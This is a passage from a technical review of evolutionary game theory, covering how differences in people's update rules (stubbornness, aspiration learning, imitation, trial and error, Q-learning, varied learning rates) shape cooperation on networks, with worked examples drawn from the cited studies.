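In *Heterogeneous Voter Models*, Masuda, Gibert and Redner (2010) studied people who copy random neighbours' opinions, each at their own rate. They showed that a tiny fraction of very stubborn people can make their opinion almost certain to win, because someone who changes at a rate r counts as much as 1/r ordinary people. Variation in these rates also made agreement take much longer. The critical ratio does not measure this delay, because it concerns only which strategy eventually takes over.

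The benefit also depends on hubs staying firm. Baxter let each person's revision rate vary over time, as when people learn new ways of speaking quickly in youth and slowly as adults. An opinion held by the slowest people was more likely to win if the rates changed slowly, but this advantage disappeared when the rates changed very fast, because everyone was then effectively alike. A hub that switches quickly between being firm and impressionable would therefore gain little influence from its firm periods.

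Peña, Volken and colleagues (2009), in *Conformity Hinders the Evolution of Cooperation on Scale-Free Networks*, found further evidence that hubs need to resist their neighbours. In their simulations and approximations, people imitated locally common behaviour as well as successful behaviour. With a fair amount of conformity, scale-free networks no longer strongly promoted cooperation, because less-connected neighbours could sway the hubs more easily. On rings, by contrast, combining the two kinds of imitation increased cooperation.

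### Networks that form around firm or well-informed people

So far the network has been fixed, with θ and s assigned to its members. Outside a model, nobody can assign firmness, but people may choose whom to connect to, so Wang lets the network grow. It starts with m + 1 people who all know one another. Newcomers then arrive one at a time, and each links to m existing members, chosen with probability proportional to their attractiveness.

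Each person has a fixed θ, drawn uniformly from a range. In some versions they also have an information level β, the fraction of their neighbours they consult, so that s is β × d rounded up. An exponent η sets how strongly newcomers respond to differences in attractiveness, and at η = 0 they choose at random. Wang compares several kinds of preference:

| Newcomers prefer people with | Compared with | Effect on cooperation |
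|---|---|---|
| High θ | Random linking | Helps, more so at higher η |
| Low θ | Random linking | Hurts, more so at higher η |
| High β | Random linking | Helps at low η, hurts at high η |
| Low β | Random linking | Hurts strongly |
| High s | Preference for high degree alone | Helps only at low η, otherwise hurts |
| High θ × d | Preference for high degree alone | Helps at low η, over a wider range than high s, and hurts at high η |

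The first two rows follow from the results on fixed networks. If newcomers prefer firm people, firm people gain more neighbours, so θ rises with degree without anyone assigning it. The hubs change their minds most easily if newcomers prefer flexible people instead. A preference for firm people should therefore help less, or not at all, in populations whose average θ is low.

The preference for informed people probably backfires because it makes the network more uneven. At high η, a few people with slightly more information receive most of the links. They may use information well, but the unevenness raises the threshold when everyone revises equally often.

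This problem is worse when newcomers respond to s, the number of people someone actually consults, which may be easier for them to observe than β. Each new link tends to increase s, which makes the person more attractive and brings in more links. The same feedback operates for θ × d. In both cases the degree distribution has a heavy tail, with a few people having far more neighbours than most. When attractiveness depends on θ or β alone, a new link does not make anyone more attractive, and very large numbers of neighbours are rare. For s at η = 1, Wang calculated the exact distribution and showed that it is the power law of a scale-free network only if everyone has the same β.

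Like a preference for s, a preference for θ × d creates large hubs, but these hubs tend to be firm, so their slowness offsets some of the damage from the uneven network. This may be why a preference for θ × d helps over a wider range.

Wang cites sociological research in which people seek out contacts who are well informed, have high status or hold firm beliefs. This research makes the preferences plausible but does not establish the value of η, which determines whether a preference for well-informed contacts helps or hurts. The model also assumes that people are firm first and attract connections as a result. If being well connected instead made people more responsive to others, the correlation between θ and degree could have the opposite sign.

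### Does heterogeneity reverse the suppression of cooperation?

Wang claims in the article's title that dynamical heterogeneity, meaning differences in how people revise their strategies, reverses the suppression of cooperation by uneven networks. In the abstract, Wang adds that this overturns the consensus that such suppression is inherent. To establish this, Wang would have to show that a scale-free network with well-placed differences supports more cooperation than a regular network of the same size and average degree.

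The article compares different allocations of θ and s on a scale-free network and, separately, on a regular network. The results show that the allocation matters much more on the scale-free network. The article does not compare the two networks' thresholds, and these results do not show which is lower, because an allocation can greatly reduce one network's threshold and still leave it above the other's.

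The gap is not always large. When people ignore their own payoffs (θ = 0), a reduction of 8 per cent would bring the scale-free threshold that Wang and colleagues found below the regular one. But nobody is firm when θ = 0. Firm hubs are beneficial only when people use personal information, and the article does not directly rank the two kinds of network when they do.

Meng and colleagues compared scale-free networks with lattices directly and found that their ranking for cooperation reversed when hubs revised slowly. *Temporal networks provide a unifying understanding of the evolution of cooperation* (2023) reports a reversal with a different cause, links that change over time. Cooperation often spread more easily when these links added up to an uneven network than when everyone had equally many neighbours. Li, Meng and colleagues, in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity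 on cooperation fixation*, also question how far results from static networks apply to real populations, whose interactions mostly change over time. There is therefore good evidence that uneven networks need not suppress cooperation, but the direct evidence comes from revision rates and changing links, not from θ and s.

A small calculation suggests that firm hubs can also reverse the order. A ring of ten people has nearly the same average degree as the double star. If everyone has θ = 0.16 and consults all their neighbours, the critical ratio is 4.4 for the ring, from the formula for regular networks, and 5.0 for the double star. When the same average θ is concentrated in the hubs, the double star's ratio falls to 3.3, which puts it ahead of the ring.

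Whether this counts as a reversal depends on the standard of comparison. If everyone on the ring ignored their own payoff, its threshold would be just under 2.7, slightly lower than that of the double star with θ = 0 throughout. Firm hubs bring the double star's threshold below the ring's only when their θ is above about 0.93. Hubs that ignore their own payoff and revise less often do so far more easily, since revising a fifth less often than the leaves is enough.

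## Mathematical results when personal experience means judging one's own success

In imitation models such as Wang's, a person's own payoff matters only relative to other people's payoffs. But people who rely on experience often judge whether they are doing well enough, and change strategy if they aren't, regardless of what others earn. Similarly, a bumblebee usually probes another flower on the same plant if the last one held enough nectar, and otherwise leaves the plant.

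Aspiration learning models this second kind of personal information. People compare their own payoff with a private standard, called the aspiration level. Because they don't copy one another, most of the effects of networks and individual differences disappear.

### How dissatisfaction leads to switching

Du, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations*, let a person who earns u and aspires to α switch to the other strategy with probability

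1 / (1 + exp(−δ × (α − u)))

This is the pairwise-comparison formula with the aspiration level in place of the neighbour's payoff. Someone whose payoff equals their aspiration level switches strategy half the time, and the probability of switching rises as their payoff falls below that level.

The cooperator from the first worked example has one cooperating neighbour out of three and earns 0 when b = 3 and c = 1. With δ = 0.1 and an aspiration of 1, this person switches to defection 52.5 per cent of the time. As a defector with the same neighbours, they would earn 1, exactly the aspiration, and would switch back 50 per cent of the time. If the neighbours never changed, the person would, in the long run, cooperate in 48.8 per cent of rounds. Raising the aspiration to 5 increases the switching probabilities to 62 and 60 per cent, but the share of rounds spent cooperating rises only to 49.0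 per cent.

An aspiration learner can start cooperating even when no neighbour does, so neither strategy takes over permanently and fixation probabilities are not useful here. Theorists instead ask whether cooperators make up more than half of the population on average in the long run, because half is their share when payoffs have no effect.

### Mixed populations as averages of uniform ones

People can differ in how they respond to disappointment as well as in what they aspire to. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Simple property of heterogeneous aspiration dynamics*, gave different groups different switching functions g. They proved that, under weak selection, the share of cooperators in the mixed population is the average of the shares in the corresponding uniform populations, weighted by the size of each group. The proof covers games with any number of players, in well-mixed populations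 and on regular networks. For the donation game their formula reduces to

share of cooperators = 1/2 − (δc/4) × the average of g′(0)/g(0)

Here g(0) is the probability that someone switches when their payoff exactly meets their aspiration, and g′(0) is how steeply that probability rises as the payoff falls below the aspiration. The table applies the formula to three switching functions from the group's simulations and calculations, with δ = 0.1 and c = 1.

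| Chance of switching when just satisfied | g′(0)/g(0) | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 0.91 | 47.7% |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 48.8% |
| 10/11 | 0.09 | 49.8% |
| Half the people 1/11, half 10/11 | 0.50 | 48.8% |

People who seldom switch strategies defect the most, because disappointment changes their small switching probability by a larger proportion. One population that mixes people who switch very rarely with people who switch very often cooperates exactly as much as a population in which everyone switches at an intermediate rate.

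The shares average because, under weak selection, each person contributes separately to the population's share. If payoffs had no effect, each aspiration learner would switch back and forth independently of their neighbours and spend half their time cooperating, however fast they switched. Everyone could therefore expect half their neighbours to cooperate, which is worth b/2 − c to a cooperator and b/2 to a defector. A small δ makes each person slightly more likely to defect, by an amount that depends only on that person's own switching function. Their neighbours also become more likely to defect, but this changes a person's expected payoff by an amount proportional to δ, and so changes that person's behaviour by an amount proportional to δ², which is negligible under weak selection.

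Imitators do not have this independence. Even when payoffs have no effect, an imitator copies a neighbour's strategy, so one person's habits can change the payoffs that others compare, as the hubs' θ did. Zhou and colleagues give another example, in which a population mixes birth-death and death-birth updating and the condition for success depends on how common each rule is.

Additivity also fails if only some people are aspiration learners. In *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* (2017), a well-mixed population of half imitators and half innovators behaved much more like a population of innovators alone. Innovators can adopt strategies that nobody around them uses. *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules* (2019) likewise reports that adding aspiration learners can raise cooperation among the imitators.

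Among aspiration learners, additivity holds under surprisingly strong selection in the public goods game. Zhou and colleagues tested groups of five in a well-mixed population and on a square lattice, with selection intensities from 0.01 to 9. The weighted average differed from the true share of cooperators by less than 0.002 when the intensity was below 1, and by less than 0.02 at all intensities tested. The linear form of the game probably helps, because contributing lowers a person's payoff by the same amount however many others contribute. Neighbours can therefore affect a person's choice only by making them more or less satisfied overall. Zhou and colleagues calculated that, in well-mixed populations, the error grows only with the third power of the selection intensity. They do not claim the same accuracy for other games.

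### Why the network drops out

The independence of aspiration learners also means that personal aspiration levels do not affect which strategy weak selection favours on regular networks, as Wu and Zhou (2018) proved in *Individualised aspiration dynamics*. They first show that cooperation is favoured when a weighted sum of the game's payoffs and everyone's aspirations is positive. If every payoff is zero, the two strategies differ only in name, so each has a share of one half, whatever people aspire to. The payoffs then add nothing to the sum, so the aspirations must add nothing either. This holds for every possible set of aspirations, so each aspiration must have a weight of zero.

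The result extends to every network, including those with hubs and with links of unequal strength. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations*, proved that aspiration learners favour cooperation in a two-player game if and only if

R + S > T + P

where R and S are a cooperator's payoffs against a cooperator and a defector, and T and P are a defector's. In words, cooperating must pay better against a partner who is equally likely to do either. That is the situation of every aspiration learner when payoffs have little effect, wherever they are on the network. The condition holds whatever mixture of aspirations and switching functions people have. It also holds whether people average their payoffs or add them up, a choice that changes the results for imitators on networks with hubs.

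*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the published version of this work, compares aspiration learning with imitation on all 112 connected networks of six people, using a game in which the condition requires R to exceed 6. Giving all six aspiration learners different switching functions did not change the threshold on any network. With imitators, changing one person's function was enough to change it. Simulations of 1,000 aspiration learners on random, regular and scale-free networks also matched the prediction.

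Du and colleagues found that in well-mixed populations, which have no network structure, aspiration learning and imitation favour the same strategy in every two-player game, but not in every game with more players. Suppose three people play, and cooperating changes a person's payoff by −1.5, +1 or 0 when neither, one or both of the others cooperate. A population of aspiration learners is usually split almost evenly between cooperators and defectors, so the case where one of the others cooperates counts twice. The sum is then −1.5 + 2 + 0 = 0.5, which favours cooperation. Under pairwise comparison, an imitation rule, the three cases count equally, and the sum is −1.5 + 1 + 0 = −0.5, which favours defection.

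### What this means for the donation game

In the donation game, R + S is b − 2c and T + P is b. The benefit b cancels when the two sums are compared, so aspiration learners never favour cooperation, however large b is and whatever the network. The critical ratio is effectively infinite on every network, as it was on the star in the earlier sections. Imitators could escape the dilemma by forming clusters of cooperators, but aspiration learners do not form such clusters.

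Cooperation does not disappear, however. *Satisfied-defect, unsatisfied-cooperate* (2018) reports that cooperators and defectors coexist under ordinary aspiration learning, whereas cooperators die out among imitators in an infinite well-mixed population. The cooperators' share of 48.8 per cent, though far above extinction, comes from people who switch strategies almost at random.

What happens when payoffs matter more? In a large well-mixed population with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 5, the equations of Zhou and colleagues give the following shares with the standard switching formula:

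| Aspiration level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of cooperators** | 12% | 33% | 48% |

The aspiration level now strongly affects cooperation, which is most common when hardly anyone is satisfied. People with high aspirations keep switching strategies, which pushes the share of cooperators towards one half. A larger benefit can reduce cooperation. If the benefit b rises from 3 to 10 while the aspiration stays at 1, the share falls from 33 to 13 per cent, because defectors become satisfied sooner and keep defecting. People would probably come to expect more as their payoffs rose, but aspirations are fixed in the theorems.

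Cooperation can be favoured if aspirations depend on strategy. When defectors aspire to α_D and cooperators to α_C, the condition of Zhou and colleagues for the donation game becomes

α_D − α_C > c

For cooperation to spread, defectors' aspirations must exceed cooperators' by more than the cost of cooperating. This resembles the earlier result that cooperation spreads if cooperators have a higher θ than defectors, and it has the same weakness, since it does not depend on the benefit b. It is less extreme, though, because the gap in aspirations must exceed the cost.

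In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) distinguish extrinsic rules, under which people compare payoffs with one another, from intrinsic rules, under which people compare their payoff with an aspiration or with what they would have earned by acting differently. In well-mixed populations where everyone plays one common game and defectors outperform cooperators, extrinsic rules put a ceiling on the rate of cooperation. Cooperation can exceed that ceiling under intrinsic rules, as they show with a public goods game in which people contribute unequal amounts.

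Self-judgement can exceed the ceiling when contributing benefits the contributor. Suppose four people share a pot and each contribution of 1 is multiplied by 5. Contributors get 1.25 back from their own contribution, so they gain by contributing. But a free-rider in the same group still earns 1 more than a contributor, so people who copy success will copy the free-rider. Self-judgement corrects that mistake. It helps less in a real dilemma, where contributing leaves people worse off and they can see this in their own payoffs.

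### When most changes of behaviour come from outside the game

Real people also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to the game, such as a new job or a change of mood. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025) show in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* that the mathematics becomes simple again if such reasons dominate. This is because people then act almost independently, as aspiration learners do under weak selection, and social influence is only a small correction.

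Suppose that, without any social influence, person i starts cooperating with probability start_i when they revise as a defector, and stops with probability stop_i when they revise as a cooperator. In the long run they cooperate for a fraction

q_i = start_i / (start_i + stop_i)

of the time. Let Δstart_i and Δstop_i be the average changes that contact with others makes to the two probabilities, calculated as if everyone still behaved independently. Social influence then changes person i's share of cooperation by approximately

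[ (1 − q_i) × Δstart_i − q_i × Δstop_i ] / (start_i + stop_i)

and averaging over everyone gives the change for the population. The formula covers any network, and each person can have their own rule, imitation included. Unlike the additivity theorem, it does not make a mixed population a simple average of uniform ones. If people differ in how much they cooperate when left alone, it still matters who lives next to whom.

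Mittal and colleagues worked out the case in which everyone uses pairwise comparison, adds up their payoffs and responds weakly to them. When T is larger than S, selection favours cooperation if

(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1)

where κ is halfway between the average number of neighbours and the average number that people's neighbours have. Hubs raise the second of these averages, so they make the condition easier to meet. So does having more neighbours in general, the opposite of the usual rule for imitators.

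On a regular network, the condition follows from considering one link between a cooperator and a defector. The cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour, and the defector has at least one cooperating neighbour. Their other neighbours are equally likely to cooperate or defect, because outside influences keep breaking up clusters. In the donation game with d neighbours, the cooperator's total payoff is therefore lower by b + dc on average, a gap that grows with the benefit b.

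For the donation game, the left-hand side of the condition is (b − c)/(b + c), which is always below 1, while the right-hand side is always above 1. Mittal and colleagues examined games ranging from the prisoner's dilemma to the harmony game, in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. They found that when outside influence was frequent, cooperation was favoured only in the harmony game. Their simulations, in which outside factors governed 90 per cent of revisions, gave the same result under both weak and strong selection. When outside influence was rare, cooperation could be favoured in a prisoner's dilemma on networks with hubs.

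The conclusion that cooperation needs a game without a dilemma is slightly too strong for two-player games in general. The condition rules out every prisoner's dilemma, but it allows some other games in which people can fail to cooperate. For example, when each individual has six neighbours, the right-hand side of the condition is 1.4. A game with R = 5, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0 has a left-hand side of 2, so it satisfies the condition, although defecting is still the better reply to a defector.

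Mittal and colleagues also applied their formula to responses measured in a laboratory experiment in which everyone had eight neighbours. When the experimenters shuffled people's neighbours, defectors started cooperating with probability 0.202 and cooperators stopped with probability 0.510. These rates alone give a cooperation level of 0.202/(0.202 + 0.510), or 0.284. Adding people's responses to stable neighbours raises the prediction by about 0.07, to roughly 0.35. Putting the response rates listed in the article into its general formula instead gives an increase of about 0.054. With either increase, about a third of people are predicted to cooperate, and social influence accounts for a small part of that cooperation.

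This small part, 0.07, may understate how much people affect one another because it measures only what stable neighbours add. Participants with shuffled neighbours were still playing with other people and reacting to what happened, so 0.284 does not describe how people behave alone.

The network's predicted effect depends on whether people respond to the fraction or the number of their neighbours who cooperate, which the experiment could not settle. If they respond to the fraction, predicted cooperation is the same on every network. If they respond to the number, each additional neighbour raises it by roughly half a percentage point. In both cases, only the average number of neighbours could matter, and hubs would have no special role. This is because these people react to what their neighbours do and ignore what their neighbours earn. Comparing payoffs would link them to people two steps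 away, whose choices affect their neighbours' payoffs.

### Alternating between trial and error and copying

In the models so far, each person either judges their own success or looks at others. In *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025), each person does both. At each revision, a person either copies a neighbour, as in death-birth updating, or with some probability starts a trial. In a trial, they switch to the other strategy for a set number of steps, while one randomly chosen person revises at every step. Afterwards, the person compares what they earned in the trial with their payoff before it, which serves as their private standard, and keeps the better strategy.

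The outcome depends mainly on how long the trial lasts. With very short trials, cooperation nearly vanishes, because a person who tries defection saves the cost of helping every neighbour and the neighbours have no time to react. In a longer trial, some neighbours revise their strategies and may copy the person trying a new one. Someone trying cooperation then gains cooperating neighbours, while someone trying defection loses them.

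Suppose that everyone has four neighbours, payoffs add up, and b = 5 and c = 1. Someone who tries cooperation loses 4 at once but gains 5 if a single neighbour follows. One such neighbour is enough whenever b/c exceeds the number of neighbours, which is also the threshold for death-birth updating in a large population. Hou and colleagues found that the critical ratio falls towards this value as trials get longer, if people judge a trial mostly by how it ends. More frequent trials raise the critical ratio. Trial and error of this kind can therefore at best match pure copying. It also works only because other people copy, since nobody would follow a cooperator in a population that learned by trial and error alone.

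Long trials are also hard to complete in this model. In a population of 100, each neighbour revises once every 100 steps on average, so four neighbours who choose almost at random produce about one act of copying in that time. But a person on trial can be chosen to revise again, which ends the trial early, and the chance of avoiding this for 100 steps is only 37 per cent.

In one version of the model, people experiment less when their payoffs are high, and the critical ratio falls below the number of neighbours. With four neighbours and trials of 500 steps, it dropped below 2. Satisfied people mostly have cooperators around them, so experiments happen mainly among defectors and break up their clusters more than those of cooperators. To support the assumption that people experiment less when their payoffs are high, Hou and colleagues give evidence that contented people seldom look for something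 better. This makes the direction of the effect plausible, but does not show that people wait long enough, or watch their neighbours' reactions closely enough, for the effect to be this large.

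## Simulations of populations with mixed or evolving rules

The theorems so far mostly assume weak selection and cover one family of rules at a time, either imitation or aspiration learning. In simulations, by contrast, researchers can give each person any rule, choose how strongly payoffs affect decisions, and count how many people still cooperate after thousands of rounds.

Many of these simulations use the weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T > 1, and all other payoffs are 0. A higher temptation T makes cooperation harder. The critical ratios of earlier sections do not carry over because this is not a donation game. Usually, players add up their payoffs, half of them cooperate at the start, and selection is strong. At a common setting, which corresponds to δ = 10, a player who picks a neighbour with a payoff 1 higher copies that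 neighbour 99.995 per cent of the time.

### When players copy the rule along with the strategy

Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked which update rules would survive if they had to compete. They put 10,000 players on a square lattice and gave each player one of two rules. Anyone who copied a neighbour's strategy also took over that neighbour's rule. They tested three rules in pairs:

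- **Imitate-the-best:** the player copies the most successful neighbour, if that neighbour earned more than the player did.
- **Replicator rule:** the player looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.
- **Moran rule:** the player ignores its own payoff and copies a neighbour with a probability proportional to that neighbour's payoff, as in death-birth updating.

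Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, ran the same contests on networks of 5,000 players who had an average of six neighbours each. The table shows which rule survived.

| Contest | Square lattice | Random network | Scale-free network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator against Moran | Replicator | Replicator | Replicator |
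| Imitate-the-best against Moran | Mostly imitate-the-best | Both: the first cooperate, the second defect | Imitate-the-best if it starts above about 60%, otherwise both |
| Replicator against imitate-the-best | Mostly replicator | Mostly replicator, but both at T near 1.3 | Replicator at high T, both at lower T |

The level of cooperation depended on which update rule prevailed. On the square lattice, the replicator rule cannot sustain cooperation by itself, and mixed populations that included it cooperated about as little as populations of replicator players alone. On scale-free networks, the same rule sustains a good deal of cooperation, so its success there did not reduce cooperation.

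Some mixed populations cooperated more than populations using either rule alone. On scale-free networks, replicator players cooperate more than imitate-the-best players, but a population that started with both rules and kept some of each cooperated more than either. A rule can also raise cooperation even if its users later die out. On the lattice, when 12 per cent of players started with imitate-the-best and the rest with the Moran rule, the Moran players died out at T between about 1.25 and 1.33, but the final population still cooperated more than one that had used only imitate-the-best from the start.

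Moyano and Sánchez argue that the replicator rule succeeds because its users rarely change. A player drops a rule only when copying someone else, so players soon lose a rule that makes them copy often. In some of their simulations, replicator players changed ten times less often than the others. To test the explanation, they let Moran players revise only once every 100 generations, and the Moran rule then beat the replicator rule. But revising less often was not always enough. When half of a population of imitate-the-best players revised 100 times less often than the rest, the slower half did not take over.

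As in the case where cooperators and defectors have different θ, a trait that individuals are slow to give up tends to spread, whether or not it is beneficial. On the lattice, for example, the replicator rule, which compares the player with one neighbour, did best, and the Moran rule, which leaves out the player's own payoff, did worst. Under weak selection, the corresponding classical rules rank in the opposite order for how well they support cooperation. Cardillo and colleagues conclude that the replicator rule is the most likely of the three to be found in nature. That follows only if individuals acquire a rule and a strategy together, as offspring might. A person who copies a colleague's decision usually cannot see how the colleague reached it.

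Strategies and update rules can also spread separately. In *Imitate or innovate*, Danku, Wang and Szolnoki (2018) let players on a square lattice pass on their strategy and their update rule in independent steps. Some players imitated a neighbour, while others used best response, working out what the other strategy would have earned against the same neighbours. The prisoner's dilemma ended in full defection, so Danku and colleagues studied two milder games.

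In the snowdrift game, best response usually beat imitation because it arranges cooperators and defectors in a checkerboard, where each player does the opposite of its neighbours and earns a high payoff. In the stag hunt, where the best reply is to match the partner, no checkerboard forms, and imitation usually won. When using best response slightly reduced a player's payoff, the winner in the snowdrift game could change three times as T rose from 1 to 2, with everything else fixed. It is therefore hard to say which rule evolution would favour in general.

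### Mixtures in which the rules are fixed

When players' update rules are fixed, a small minority using a different rule can undermine cooperation. In Moyano and Sánchez's lattice simulations, imitate-the-best players sustained cooperation by forming clusters, but replacing even 1 per cent of them with replicator players greatly reduced cooperation or ended it. Another simulation, with T = 1.2, started with 12 per cent of players using imitate-the-best and the rest using the Moran rule. Cooperation vanished after about 300 generations when the rules were fixed, but about three quarters of players ended up cooperating when they could copy rules. This happened because the Moran rule died out.

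*Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games* reports a similar loss of cooperation when innovators, who use best response, share a network with imitators. In a well-mixed population, more innovators meant more cooperation at every T above 1. But on a square lattice of 10,000 players, a half-and-half mixture cooperated less than either pure population when T was between about 0.8 and 1.03. The same dip appeared on a triangular lattice and on random and scale-free networks. Above T = 1.04, where imitators alone no longer cooperate, a population of only innovators always cooperated most.

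The dip occurs because imitating cooperators survive in compact clusters, while cooperating innovators are scattered. At T = 1, cooperating and defecting give an innovator the same payoff, so innovators choose at random. An innovator inside a cluster therefore often defects and earns a high payoff from the cooperators around it, and imitators then copy it. The number of defecting imitators was highest when only a fifth of the population were innovators.

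The result is less relevant to social dilemmas than the range of T suggests. Below T = 1, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator, so only the narrow band above 1 involves a prisoner's dilemma. The innovators' cooperation also depends on using the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which an innovator surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating. In the donation game, an innovator always gains by defecting and would seldom cooperate unless the cost of cooperating were small compared with the noise in its decisions.

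Szolnoki and Danku (2018), in *Dynamic-sensitive cooperation in the presence of multiple strategy updating rules*, mixed pairwise comparison with death-birth updating in two ways, using the weak prisoner's dilemma on a square lattice. In the first, every player used death-birth updating with probability q at each revision and pairwise comparison otherwise. In the second, a fixed share q of players always used death-birth updating and the rest always used pairwise comparison. When every player used both rules, even a small q could support cooperation. When each player kept one rule, a minority of death-birth players could not sustain cooperation, because most of their neighbours used pairwise comparison and had already turned to defection. Cooperation then survived only if death-birth players were common enough to form a connected cluster across the lattice.

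They also gave players a learning activity w, which multiplies the chance of copying under pairwise comparison. If everyone uses only that rule, a common w only slows the population's evolution. But when players drew a rule at random for each revision, the value of w could determine whether the population ended in full defection or full cooperation. At T = 1.3 and q = 0.2, cooperators died out if everyone had w = 1 but coexisted with defectors if everyone had w = 0.1.

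A w of 0.1 has the same effect as skipping nine out of ten pairwise comparisons. If 20 of every 100 revisions follow the death-birth rule, only 8 of the other 80 still have an effect, so death-birth updating accounts for 71 per cent of the revisions that have an effect instead of 20. Changing w therefore changes the mixture of rules when players do not have fixed rules. When each player has a fixed rule, a lower w slows the imitators but does not change the number of death-birth players, and Szolnoki and Danku found that w had no effect in that case.

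Players could copy w as well as strategies, and low values of w became more common, which helped cooperation. In a second version, players differed in how readily others copied them. Populations cooperated more when everyone was hard to copy, but players who were easy to copy took over and cooperation fell. Selection among traits can therefore move a population away from the mixture that would benefit it most.

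The evidence on conformity is also mixed. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, cite two earlier studies in which combining payoff-based imitation with conformist copying raised cooperation. But Peña and colleagues found that conformity can remove the advantage that scale-free networks give cooperators. Conformity favours whichever strategy is already common, so its effect depends on whether cooperators are in the majority where it operates.

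### Populations of learning algorithms

The players in the next two studies use Q-learning, a method from machine learning. A Q-learner keeps a table that scores each action in each situation, and usually takes the action with the highest score. After every round it adjusts the score of the action it took:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (payoff + γ × best score in the new situation)

In both studies, the learning rate α is 0.1, the weight on future rewards γ is 0.9, and learners try a random action 1 per cent of the time. The 10,000 players sit on a square lattice and play a donation game with benefit b = 1.1 and cost c = 0.1, a ratio of 11.

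Sheng and colleagues mixed Q-learners with players who repeat the last action of one randomly chosen neighbour. They call this rule tit-for-tat, but it is the case θ = 0 and s = 1 from the first section, in which strategies spread by neutral drift. The two kinds of player cooperated much more together than apart:

| Population | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| Q-learners only | 29% |
| Tit-for-tat players only | about 50%, the starting share |
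| Half of each | 86% |
| More than 80% tit-for-tat, the rest Q-learners | almost 100% |

Q-learners cooperate because their tit-for-tat neighbours copy them. Cooperating for one round lowers a Q-learner's payoff by 0.1 for each of its four neighbours, or 0.4 in total. Each tit-for-tat neighbour has a one in four chance of copying it in the next round, and a neighbour that cooperates instead of defecting adds 1.1 to the Q-learner's payoff. After discounting, the expected gain is about 0.25 per tit-for-tat neighbour, so two are enough to offset the loss. Sheng and colleagues found that Q-learners with two or more tit-for-tat neighbours learned to prefer cooperation in every situation, while those with none learned to defect.

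A few Q-learners can lead a whole population to cooperate, as a few stubborn people can sway everyone else in the voter model. Cooperation was higher still when each player switched at random between the two rules, because no two neighbours then remained Q-learners long enough to learn defection from each other.

*Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a population of Q-learners and conditional cooperators, who cooperate only if at least a fixed number of their four neighbours cooperated in the previous round. Having more conditional cooperators increased cooperation when this threshold was two or less and reduced it when the threshold was four.

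With a threshold of three, conditional cooperators on their own ended in full defection, since few of them had three cooperating neighbours at the start. When they made up about 30 per cent of the population, cooperation was higher than among Q-learners alone, because the Q-learners learned to cooperate often enough to meet the threshold. When there were many more conditional cooperators, their neighbours were mostly one another, and the Q-learners stopped cooperating. If players switched between the two rules at random, cooperation dropped sharply twice, from 75 to 25 per cent when the probability of acting as a conditional cooperator passed 33 per cent, and then to zero at about 41 per cent.

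The peak at 30 per cent depends on the sharp threshold. When Zhao and colleagues let the probability of cooperating rise gradually with the number of cooperating neighbours, the peak disappeared. Q-learners alone cooperated 47 per cent of the time in this study and 29 per cent in the previous one, although the game, lattice and learning settings were the same. This difference is more likely to come from how the learners distinguish situations than from one study averaging payoffs and the other adding them up, which only rescales the scores on a lattice. In the first study, learners keep their own last action separate from the number of cooperating neighbours, and in the second they see only the total number of cooperators, including themselves.

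### When slow learners preserve reciprocity

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 players who all use the same learning rule and differ only in how fast they learn. There is no network, and each player plays a long repeated donation game with every other player. A strategy consists of two probabilities: reciprocity, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. At each step, players change both probabilities in the direction that raises their own average payoff fastest, by an amount proportional to their learning rate.

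With b = 1 and c = 0.5, a population in which every player had a learning rate of 0.2 ended in permanent defection. When the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population ended up near generous tit-for-tat. Players using this strategy almost always return cooperation, forgive about half of all defections, and earn nearly as much as if everyone always cooperated.

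Let r be a partner's reciprocity minus their forgiveness. If a player cooperates one more time, the partner cooperates r more times on average, so the player gains br and loses c. Cooperating more is worthwhile only against partners whose r exceeds c/b, which is one half here. Strategies are random at the start and r is zero on average, so everyone begins to cooperate less.

Fast learners soon become defectors. Slow learners have hardly changed by then, and some of them still have high reciprocity. They now meet mostly defectors, and against a defector only forgiveness matters, because there is almost never any cooperation to return. In a population of only defectors, forgiveness would fall 999 times as fast as reciprocity. The slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity. If enough of them do, cooperating with them gives a higher payoff than defecting, so the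 others become more reciprocal too, and forgiveness then recovers.

To test when variation in learning rates matters, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the rates at the moment when forgiveness had collapsed. Populations that switched from varied to equal rates still reached cooperation, provided the new rates were low enough, while those that switched from equal to varied rates still ended in defection. Variation therefore matters in the early stage, when it preserves reciprocity. It also helped populations recover from random changes to some players' strategies. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied rates always regained full reciprocity, and those with equal rates never did.

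Among imitators on a regular network, by contrast, random variation in revision rates has almost no effect. The slow learners also don't need a special position, unlike the slow hubs in Meng and colleagues' study. Reciprocity can also persist without variation in learning rates. When all learning rates were equal and each step included a little random noise, the population also reached a state close to generous tit-for-tat. At some benefit-to-cost ratios, no amount of variation in learning rates preserved reciprocity.

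### Social comparison and its best configurations

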